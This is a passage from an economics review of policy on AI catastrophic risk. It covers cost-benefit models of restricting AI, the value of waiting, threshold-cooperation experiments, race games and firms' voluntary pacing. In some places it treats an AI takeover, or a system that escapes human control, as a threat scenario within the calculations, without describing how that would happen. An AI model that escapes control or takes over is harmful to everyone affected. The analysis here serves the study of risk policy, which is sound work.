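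Much of the contrast with Jones comes from the value of life. Jones bases his value on what people and governments pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when risk aversion is 1.5. Valuing it at six years of consumption, as Jones does, would raise the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent with the same growth, discount rate and risk aversion. Their conclusion that AI should be almost completely safe before anyone builds it therefore depends heavily on their assumption about subsistence, which is unrelated to AI.

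The timing of the danger matters too. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with a discount rate of 3 percent, society should still go ahead even if extinction were certain to follow the AI takeover, provided it came at least 196 years later. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the delay would have to be at least 613 years.

### Paying to make AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those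 it infected.

The right amount also depends on what the money would achieve, which nobody knows. In his main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the lives of people already alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

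In Jones's model, if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount to spend on reducing it is 8.3 percent of output. At 0.1 percent, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would do too little good to justify spending it. His approximate formula implies that spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about a third of 1 percent. He also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output but was zero in a third of the runs. Two governments that share Jones's values and disagree only about the risk could therefore reasonably adopt very different policies.

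Growiec and Prettner find that people would pay even more, giving up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with a risk aversion of one. Because their incomes would be growing by 30 percent a year, their consumption would be only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been.

These calculations cover spending on safety research and similar measures, whereas a restriction would reduce or delay growth. They still indicate how large a sacrifice a restriction could justify if it removed the same amount of danger.

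### The value of waiting

The decision-maker has so far made one choice using today's evidence, but many proposals for restricting AI would allow time to learn more. Suppose a new AI system would bring 1 unit of benefit in the coming year and, if it is safe, another 10 units later. If it is dangerous, which has a 10 percent chance, it would instead do 50 units of harm later, or 5 units if someone noticed the danger and withdrew it. The expected payoffs depend on what people can learn about the danger and whether they can withdraw the system.

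| Situation | Allow now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests will reveal any danger within a year, and nobody can withdraw the system after release | 5 | 9 |
| Nothing will reveal the danger in time, and nobody can withdraw the system | 5 | 4 |
| Only real use will reveal the danger, and the government can then withdraw the system | 9.5 | 8.5 |

In the first row, allowing the system now has a positive expected payoff, so a simple comparison of gains and losses would favour it. Waiting is still better, because it gives up 1 unit and avoids an expected loss of 5. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. They showed that even a decision-maker with no aversion to risk should hold an irreversible project to a higher standard when better information is coming.

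Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of learning more about a danger can justify taking more risk today, because people who expect to understand the danger better later also expect to manage it better. In their model, where people can still adjust later, the prospect of learning reduces caution when relative risk aversion is above one. The high risk aversion that makes people in Jones's models reject large gambles could therefore also make them less cautious while they wait for evidence.

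Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument for waiting to technologies such as AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Suppose society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and any such disaster has about a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. That estimate should fall to about 8 percent after ten years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after twenty.

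Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up only when it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

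Jones finds that faster growth makes a larger gamble worthwhile, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be a reason to go more slowly. In Jones's model, society has to accept or reject the gamble, while in theirs, society can postpone it. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also means that society loses less from a short delay, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and would still arrive.

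Their argument for delay assumes that the evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this with the assumption that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, and does 4 units of harm in each if it is harmful. A government that ignored learning would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. But if the government can withdraw a harmful system after the first period, and cares equally about both periods, it should adopt AI whenever the chance of harm is below 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, it expects to lose 0.6 units at first and gain 0.6 units later, once it knows whether to continue. (The draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit,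 but this one follows from its own account of the payoffs.)

If the government cannot reverse adoption, it has reasons both to experiment and to hold back. In the same example, it should begin with full adoption only if the chance of harm is below one in seven. If the chance is one in four, it should begin with half of full adoption. Limited use then serves as a test, but it risks some permanent harm.

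Which assumption fits AI probably depends on the harm. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but they may not discover how millions of chatbots affect schooling until students use them. Some tests are themselves dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Learning by use is a poor argument for moving quickly when the risk is extinction, because nobody could withdraw the system afterwards. The argument is stronger if smaller accidents would give warning of larger ones. Restrictions tied to warning signs also depend on such warnings.

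A pause doesn't produce knowledge by itself either. In the second row of the table, nobody learns anything during the pause, and the only effect is the loss of a year of benefits. A moratorium that also stopped safety researchers from studying advanced systems might come close to this.

### Acting on the worst estimate

Combining the experts' estimates gives the decision-maker a single probability to act on, but hides that nobody knows the real one. Many people dislike betting on unknown odds, as Ellsberg found with his urns. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a formal rule for such people. The decision-maker keeps a whole set of probabilities, calculates how well each policy would do under the probability least favourable to it, and chooses the policy that does best in that calculation.

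In the earlier example, estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent. The worst expected loss is 10 units without the restriction and 6 with it, made up of the 1-unit cost and 5 units from the remaining 5 percent chance of losing 100. The rule therefore favours the restriction, just as it would if everyone agreed on 10 percent.

This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates belong in the set. If the decision-maker includes Yampolskiy's 99 percent, the rule justifies any restriction that halves the danger and costs less than 49.5 units, or almost half the cost of the catastrophe. One could exclude estimates that seem unreasonable, but the experts disagree about which ones those are.

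The economist Martin Weitzman focused on uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe might be. If each tenfold increase in a disaster's size makes it a hundred times less likely, larger disasters add less and less to the total expected loss, and we can safely ignore the most extreme ones. But if each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, every step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before. A distribution in which extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly has a "fat tail", and cases that nobody has observed account for most of the expected loss.

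Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change has a fat tail because scientists have to estimate the chance of extreme warming from limited data. He also assumed that each remaining dollar becomes enormously valuable as people approach ruin. Under these assumptions, there is no limit to what society should pay to reduce the danger. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that people would make unlimited sacrifices to avoid even a minute chance of ruin, which they don't do when they drive or cross the road. Weitzman accepted that any practical calculation needs an upper limit on the loss, and that the answer may depend heavily on where that limit is.

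Extinction provides such a limit if we count only people alive now, as Jones does when he uses the ordinary value of a life. The limit is much higher if we also count everyone who might live later. If future people together matter a thousand times as much as the present population, the break-even probability in the example falls from 2 percent to 0.002 percent, and even most sceptics' estimates would be high enough to justify the restriction.

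### The dangers of restriction

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every available choice, including regulation, because regulation can also cause harm. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they may focus on the side effects of a new medicine and forget the patients who die while a regulator studies it.

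We can include such dangers in the break-even calculation. Suppose the restriction that costs 1 unit also creates a 1 percent chance of a different 100-unit disaster, perhaps because society lacks a tool it needs in a pandemic. The restriction's expected cost then rises from 1 unit to 2, which raises its break-even probability from 2 to 4 percent. An arithmetic mean of 5.05 percent would still justify the restriction. If the chance of the other disaster were 2 percent, the break-even probability would be 6 percent, and the mean would no longer justify it.

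The same objection applies to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the chance of that other disaster could be anything from zero to 5 percent, the worst expected loss is 11 units with the restriction and 10 without it, so a decision-maker who follows the rule would leave AI unrestricted. Caution about unknown odds favours restricting AI only if the dangers of the restriction are small or well understood.

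Delayed benefits are the most predictable of these dangers. In one of Jones's cases, 1 percent of people die each year and AI would halve that rate. Each year of delay would then lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5 percent of the population. If we count only deaths among people now alive, a one-year pause must lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. The real threshold would be lower because most people who die of ordinary causes are old, while extinction would also kill young people, who have many more years left to live. It would be lower still if the AI took decades to produce cures.

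Although Sunstein rejected some forms of precaution, he thought a government could reasonably guard against the worst outcome when that outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, provided the government also considers what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. For AI, this would mean comparing the worst consequences of a pause with those of going ahead.

Another worry is that very small probabilities could dominate every decision. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of a trillion units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000 units, and a government should spend up to 500 units to halve that chance. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then demand almost any sacrifice. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar complaint about arguments that rest on the huge number of people who might live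 in the future. They object that these arguments imply the present generation should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if that requires extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without this reasoning, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

One response is to ignore any probability below some small limit. But a government could then approve a thousand projects, each with a risk just under the limit, and end up with a large combined risk that it never considered. It could avoid this by setting a maximum on how bad it judges any outcome to be, but then additional deaths would hardly count beyond some point.

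The worry applies more to someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and supports a moratorium because trillions of people might otherwise never live than to most people in the AI debate, who give much higher estimates. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent is not negligible, since homeowners routinely insure against fires that are no more likely than that in a given year.

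## What happens to cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

A single decision-maker who controlled all AI development could weigh the drawbacks of a restriction against its benefits and act on the result. This is harder for several companies or governments, because each bears the full burden of its own restraint but receives only a share of the benefit. They might all agree that preventing a catastrophe is worth the sacrifice and still fail to prevent it. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem, mainly with climate change in mind, by paying volunteers to play games in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a loss.

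### The poker-chip game

The 2012 poker-chip experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg involved 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips for the common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Students also received a separate payment of €20 so that nobody would go home in debt if the pool missed the threshold.

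The cheap chips represent ordinary cuts in pollution, and the costly ones represent expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ten students could supply only 100 cheap chips between them, so a group had to buy some costly ones to make itself safe.

After five practice rounds with changing partners, the students played once for real. Each proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to honour them. Then all ten students bought their chips at the same time.

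A hundred students played each of four versions of the game. The threshold was either 150 chips or somewhere between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20.

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold, the loss was almost always certain. With a known loss of €15, not knowing the threshold lowered the mean pool from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups bought 100 chips or fewer, so they had no chance of escaping the loss. The tenth bought 107 and had a 7 percent chance.

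The pledges did not help these groups. Students who knew the threshold pledged 14.7 chips on average and bought 15.1, while those who faced the range from 100 to 200 pledged 15.8 and bought 7.7. About 98 percent of the students who knew both the threshold and the loss bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with only 18 percent when the threshold was uncertain.

### Why an unknown threshold changes the game

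If a group knows that the threshold is 150 and every member buys 15 chips, each student ends up with €12.50, which is €5 left unspent plus €7.50 from the pool. A student who skips the five costly chips saves €5, but the pool then stops at 145 and everyone loses €15. That student ends up with only €2.25, so nobody gains by cheating as long as the others keep their promises. But one student's chips are wasted if the others buy nothing, so the group faces a coordination game.

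Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each costly chip bought within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each of the ten members. The chip also pays each member 5 cents, so for a price of €1 it returns 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Buying it therefore benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off, whatever the others do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

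If all ten students bought all 20 chips, they would certainly avoid the loss, and each would end up with €10. A student who bought only the ten cheap chips while the others bought all 20 would keep another €10, receive 50 cents less from the pool and face a 10 percent chance of losing €15, leaving an expected €18. But if every student bought only the cheap chips, the pool would hold only 100 chips, the loss would be certain, and each would end up with nothing except the separate €20.

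Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not create this temptation. The last chip needed to reach a known threshold of 150 costs €1 and saves its buyer at least €10, so it is worth buying whatever the loss turns out to be.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip reduces the danger. In a range that is 50 chips wide, each chip lowers the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points, which is worth 30 cents to its buyer. Every chip also pays 5 cents, so a costly chip, priced at €1, breaks even when the range is about 15.8 chips wide. Cooperation should be possible in narrower ranges and collapse in wider ones.

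Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three new ranges, with 100 students in each. The table includes two versions from 2012 for comparison.

| Threshold | Return to the buyer of one costly chip | Mean pool | Chance of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
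| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 151 | Eight of ten groups were safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | Four groups were safe, and six had a 30 to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | One group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 ended successful cooperation. Many students in the wider ranges still bought their ten cheap chips and stopped there, whereas theory predicts that completely selfish players would buy none. The students also told Barrett and Dannenberg that they made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. That may be why the proposals grew more ambitious as uncertainty increased, even though contributions shrank.

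The limit of 15.8 chips applies only to this game. It equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so a worse catastrophe makes cooperation possible under greater uncertainty. If each student stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would be about 105 chips, and the range from 100 to 200 would be just narrow enough for cooperation to be possible.

### When the odds are unknown too

The students in these games knew the odds of each threshold, but nobody knows them for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested whether unknown odds make cooperation harder still. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

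Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. In the ambiguous version, a student in another room set the odds by distributing 52 balls among those 13 values, without knowing what the balls were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew how the student had distributed them.

Groups contributed €121 on average when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither. All ten groups with a known threshold reached it. Only two of the ten groups with known odds contributed as much as €120, and none of those with unknown odds did.

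The evidence that ambiguity does additional harm is weaker than these averages suggest. Contributions in the ambiguous version ranged from €26 to €118, and Dannenberg and colleagues report a clear statistical difference only between groups that knew the threshold and groups that did not. The €101 was also close to the best total for a group that knew the odds, which was €100. That total gave the group only a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss, but contributing more was not worthwhile because each euro that players contribute leaves them with less to lose.

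When the threshold was ambiguous, a group's first payments predicted its later contributions well, but its proposals barely did. One group paid €6 in the first round and had contributed €26 by the end, while another paid €14 and had contributed €118. Afterwards, 40 percent of players in the ambiguous version said they had paid less than they planned because others had paid little, compared with 3 percent when the threshold was known. Without a known threshold, players seem to have relied on one another's behaviour, which they could not judge well from proposals that cost nothing to make.

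### Whether a warning can rescue a group

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a similar ten-round game to test whether such information would revive cooperation. The 240 participants each had $40 and played in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between zero and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise message that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

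| What the group knew | Mean contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning had no reliable effect. The more precise one clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could still be due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups given the more precise warning got past $132, where the loss was impossible, although another $2 from each player would have taken the average group that far. Most of the others aimed for the middle of the range, which left them with about an even chance of disaster.

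A warning could also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played in groups of five. Some groups began by believing that the threshold for avoiding the danger was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165 or between 145 and 155. They contributed much more than groups that received no warning. However, a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the second half, so one that had contributed only 40 by then could no longer reach 145, the lowest possible threshold under the more precise warning. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that warnings may help groups avoid the threshold they originally expected but not be enough to avoid the nearer one.

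A conditional pause on AI development depends on warnings of this kind. These results suggest that the warning would have to be precise, and that developers would need to prepare before it appeared. A government that waits for the warning before building an inspection agency could be in the same position as a group that has contributed too little by half-time.

### Experiments in which cooperation held up

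Uncertainty about the threshold reduced cooperation less in some other experiments. In *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe* (Brown and Kroll, 2017), 378 students played a ten-round game in groups of six, with no proposals or pledges. When each player had $40 and the threshold could be anywhere from zero to $120, a group of purely selfish players should have contributed about $36. The groups contributed $94 on average (a figure caption gives $88), compared with $113 when the threshold was $120 and missing it meant a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

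Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is less harmful in games with many rounds. But in the ten-round games in which groups kept contributing, the range of possible thresholds also often began at zero, so every payment reduced the danger from the start. In the poker-chip game, the first 100 chips gave no protection when the threshold was between 100 and 200, so a student who doubted the group would reach 100 had no reason to buy even a cheap chip.

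The effect of uncertainty also seems to depend on how much people must give up to avoid the danger. In the experiment with 750 people, uncertainty had no clear effect on total contributions when the threshold averaged half of the group's tokens, but reduced them when it averaged three quarters. Uncertainty may therefore be a smaller obstacle to an agreement on safety tests than to a moratorium, which would require a larger sacrifice.

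*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the poker-chip result. It closely copied that experiment, with groups of ten, non-binding pledges and a threshold between 100 and 200, but uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions or on the chance of reaching the threshold. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their students mostly kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to learn how others behaved, but they cannot say which of these differences mattered. Their costly chips were also cheaper, at 50 cents. Each returned 20 cents to its buyer, so buying one meant a net sacrifice of 30 cents instead of 80, though the game was still a prisoner's dilemma.

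The experiments support the claim that an uncertain threshold gives people a reason to contribute too little, but they do not show that people will always act on that reason, especially when contributing is cheap and every contribution helps.

### How far the results apply to AI

Only a few companies and governments can develop the most advanced AI, which may make cooperation easier. When the threshold is between 100 and 200, a costly chip is worth €2 to the group, or 20 cents to each of ten players. If two players shared the same total gains and losses, each would receive €1, the price of the chip, so contributing would no longer be a sacrifice. Similarly, *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if avoiding a climate threshold requires both China and the United States to cut emissions, each has a selfish reason to do so when it expects enough others to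 act. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens that reason.

This advantage of small numbers disappears if the players do not bear the losses themselves. An AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a cyberattack that shut down hospitals around the world. Human extinction would also kill the company's owners and employees, so they have a stronger selfish reason to prevent it, if they believe it could happen.

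The students all knew that missing the threshold would cost them money, but some experts doubt that AI has a threshold at all. A student who thought the threshold had only a 50% chance of being real should have counted the €15 loss as €7.50. That would have halved the widest range in which cooperation made sense, from 15.8 chips to 7.9. Doubts about whether an AI catastrophe is possible could therefore make cooperation harder, even though the severity of such a catastrophe could make it easier.

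A student in the laboratory also gained little by not buying a costly chip. It saved €1, and the other students' contributions brought only the usual share of the pool. By contrast, an AI company that carries on while its rivals stop may win their customers, and a state may gain a military advantage. If not buying a chip earned the student another €1, buying it would effectively cost €2, and cooperation would make sense only in ranges narrower than about 7.7 chips. Even the range from 145 to 155, in which students cooperated well, would be too wide. Models of AI races examine these private gains in more detail.

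Compliance was easy to check in the experiments because the computer counted every contribution, and players in the ten-round games could see what each of the others had paid. But developers can train AI systems in private, so outsiders may not know whether they have kept a promise to stop. Since many players reduced their own payments when others paid little, suspicion of cheating alone could lead an honest developer to resume training.

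The poker-chip game may also differ from AI in whether one player's effort can make up for another's failure. In the game, a generous student could buy the chips that a selfish one did not. AI developers could compensate for one another in the same way if the danger depended on their combined efforts. But if a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, safety would depend on the least careful developer.

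Carlsson and colleagues also tested a version of their game in which the group avoided the loss only if every member individually reached the threshold. Groups usually succeeded when they knew that each member needed 15 chips. When the required number could be anything from 10 to 20, they almost always failed. This version is probably the closest to the fear that one company could build an AI system that escapes human control, and its results give less reason for optimism than those for combined contributions.

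### Whether people could draw the line themselves

If scientists cannot locate the threshold, governments or companies could choose a line and agree to treat it as the threshold. Some AI companies name dangerous capabilities in their policies, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help, and promise stronger safeguards once a system has them. The European Union's AI Act sets a line in law by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it gives the model's developer additional duties.

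Some evidence suggests that a clear target helps even when it leaves the incentives the same. In another version of their game, Brown and Kroll told students that the target was $120 and that the chance of losing their money would fall steadily as contributions approached it. This was mathematically equivalent to an unknown threshold between zero and $120. Yet average contributions rose from $94 to $110, and groups reached $120 a quarter of the time instead of never. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and others, in which groups were slightly more likely to reach the final target if they also had to meet an intermediate one by the middle of the game. A series of capability thresholds might help developers in the same way.

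However, reaching the $120 target in Brown and Kroll's game made students completely safe. An agreed line for AI would not guarantee safety, and people might move it when it became inconvenient or their view of the danger changed. Governments endorsed a 2°C limit on global warming in 2009, and within a year they were discussing 1.5°C.

An agreed target also lacks the automatic punishment that makes a known threshold effective. Suppose a group facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 agrees to aim for 150. The last costly chip needed returns only 20 cents to its buyer, so everyone still has a reason to cheat. A fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would remove that reason, provided the group could see who had failed to buy. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries need to create such penalties themselves when the threshold is too uncertain to deter cheating. Their example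 is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

For AI, a penalty would also require a line that inspectors can measure. Counting the computing operations used in training is fairly easy, but a model trained with fewer operations may be more dangerous than one trained with more. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but a test may miss an ability that a more skilful tester would have found. If each company writes its own definition and runs its own tests, its rivals may not know whether it has crossed the line. A developer who thinks the danger lies far beyond the line, or does not exist, would have little reason other than the penalty to stop there.

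## Rival developers and states with different estimates of the danger

Suppose countries A and B are both close to building a much more capable kind of AI. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 100. If either or both race, there is the same chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Without a disaster, each gets 110 if both race. If only one races, it gets 130 and its rival gets 40. The table gives A's expected payoffs.

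| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both pause | Both race | A races alone | A pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 107.8 | 127.4 | 39.2 |
| 16% | 100 | 92.4 | 109.2 | 33.6 |
| 30% | 100 | 77 | 91 | 28 |

If the chance of disaster is p, a joint race is worth 110 × (1 − p), which is less than a joint pause when p is above about 9 percent. Racing alone is worth 130 × (1 − p), so a country will not break a joint pause when p is above about 23 percent. If both countries believe the chance is below 9 percent, they prefer the race and have nothing to negotiate. Between 9 and 23 percent they face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 23 percent a coordination game, in which trust is enough to sustain a pause.

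Now suppose A believes the chance is 2 percent and B believes it is 30 percent. A will race whatever B does. B would keep to a joint pause if A did, but it can see that A will race, in which case it expects 77 from racing and 28 from pausing. So both race, and B's fear of AI makes no difference to the outcome. If both had believed the average of their estimates, 16 percent, they would at least have agreed that a joint pause was better and could have looked for a way to enforce it.

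If B doesn't know what A believes, it should pause only if it thinks A is at least 84 percent likely to pause too. A country can therefore be very worried about AI and still race, because it doubts that its rival is worried. It can't easily find out by asking, since a rival that intends to race alone also gains by persuading the other country that racing is dangerous.

A and B could still strike a bargain despite their disagreement. B values a joint pause 23 more than a joint race, while A values it 7.8 less, so B could offer A something worth between 7.8 and 23 to pause. But if A could race in secret while B paused, B would have to offer 27.4 to make A prefer pausing, which is more than the 23 B gains from the pause. The bargain works only if B would quickly notice a breach and start racing too.

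These figures assume that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two racing each other. If a country racing alone ran only half the risk because no rival was hurrying it, it would be willing to break the pause unless it put the risk of a joint race above 46 percent.

### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer may race because it expects to gain, but developers who care only about the good of humanity can also end up doing what the least worried of them thinks best. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

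Suppose five developers could each publish a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Publishing it would be dangerous, but each developer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, that chance rises to 89 percent.

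Shared mistakes weaken the curse. If all five developers relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 20 percent. Real developers' mistakes are probably partly shared, since they use some of the same tests and read the same research.

Bostrom and his co-authors compared the problem to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. A careful developer could allow for this, as a careful bidder does. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each developer independently judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. A developer that judges the model safe should be 80 percent confident that it is. If the developer then learns that its four rivals all judged the model dangerous, its confidence should fall to 1.5 percent.

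That correction assumes that the developer thinks its rivals are as reliable as it is, but people in the debate about AI risk often don't see their rivals that way. A sceptical developer might think that four worried rivals are all making the same mistake, particularly if all four learned about AI safety from the same people.

The developers could also agree to decide together. If publishing required the consent of at least three of the five, the chance of wrongly publishing would be about 6 percent. If every developer had a veto, it would be only 0.03 percent, but the decision would then rest with the most pessimistic developer instead of the most optimistic one. If the model is safe and each developer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them vetoes a product that may be valuable.

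### When firms would slow down by themselves

Developers can also change speed and respond to one another. Calls from company leaders for a slower pace prompted Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the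 leading firm moves further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger at once, because the existing system remains above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. As an invented example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent and cuts its rival's by 10 percent. A firm that chooses safety advances half as fast as one that races, and the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold.

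If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no danger. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth than if both slowed down. Its own progress adds 10 percent a year instead of 20, while its rival's progress still subtracts 10, so it loses 10 points of growth. In return, it is safe for as long as it stays ahead, because only the leader's capability adds to the danger. Slowing down alone is worthwhile if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

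| Hazard in this example | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5 to 10% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α, where α is what racing adds to a firm's profit growth, β is what it takes from its rival's, and g is the speed of a firm that chooses safety as a fraction of racing speed. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

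In the middle region, the threat of a race can keep the firms at the safe pace, because each expects its rival to race forever if it abandons that pace. In the top region, a sufficiently frightened leader will slow down by itself for a while. The opening game has no equivalent of this region. A country that paused alone in that game gained no protection, so even a very frightened one would race if its rival did.

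The hazards in the example are high. At 5 percent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 39 percent, much higher than most researchers' estimates for AI. If profits grew faster with capability than they do in the example, only an even greater hazard would slow the firms down. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down sooner.

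Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, even though it also makes racing less dangerous. It narrows the difference in speed between the two, so firms give up less by pacing. If safety research in the example advanced at three quarters of racing speed, the limits would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent.

The leader also keeps racing if capabilities start far above the safety threshold, even when pacing would be stable closer to the threshold. A pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed to the hazard throughout. People who think today's AI is already well ahead of safety research therefore have reason to expect less voluntary restraint.

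AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at any delay when the hazard is low, can last at any delay when the hazard is high, and in between lasts only if the delay is short enough.

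In the example, firms that discount future profits by 15 percent a year keep pacing despite a delay of up to about two years when the hazard is 6 percent, but only up to about one year when it is 5.5 percent. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased systems would shorten the delay. They would be most useful to firms that only just prefer pacing to racing.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

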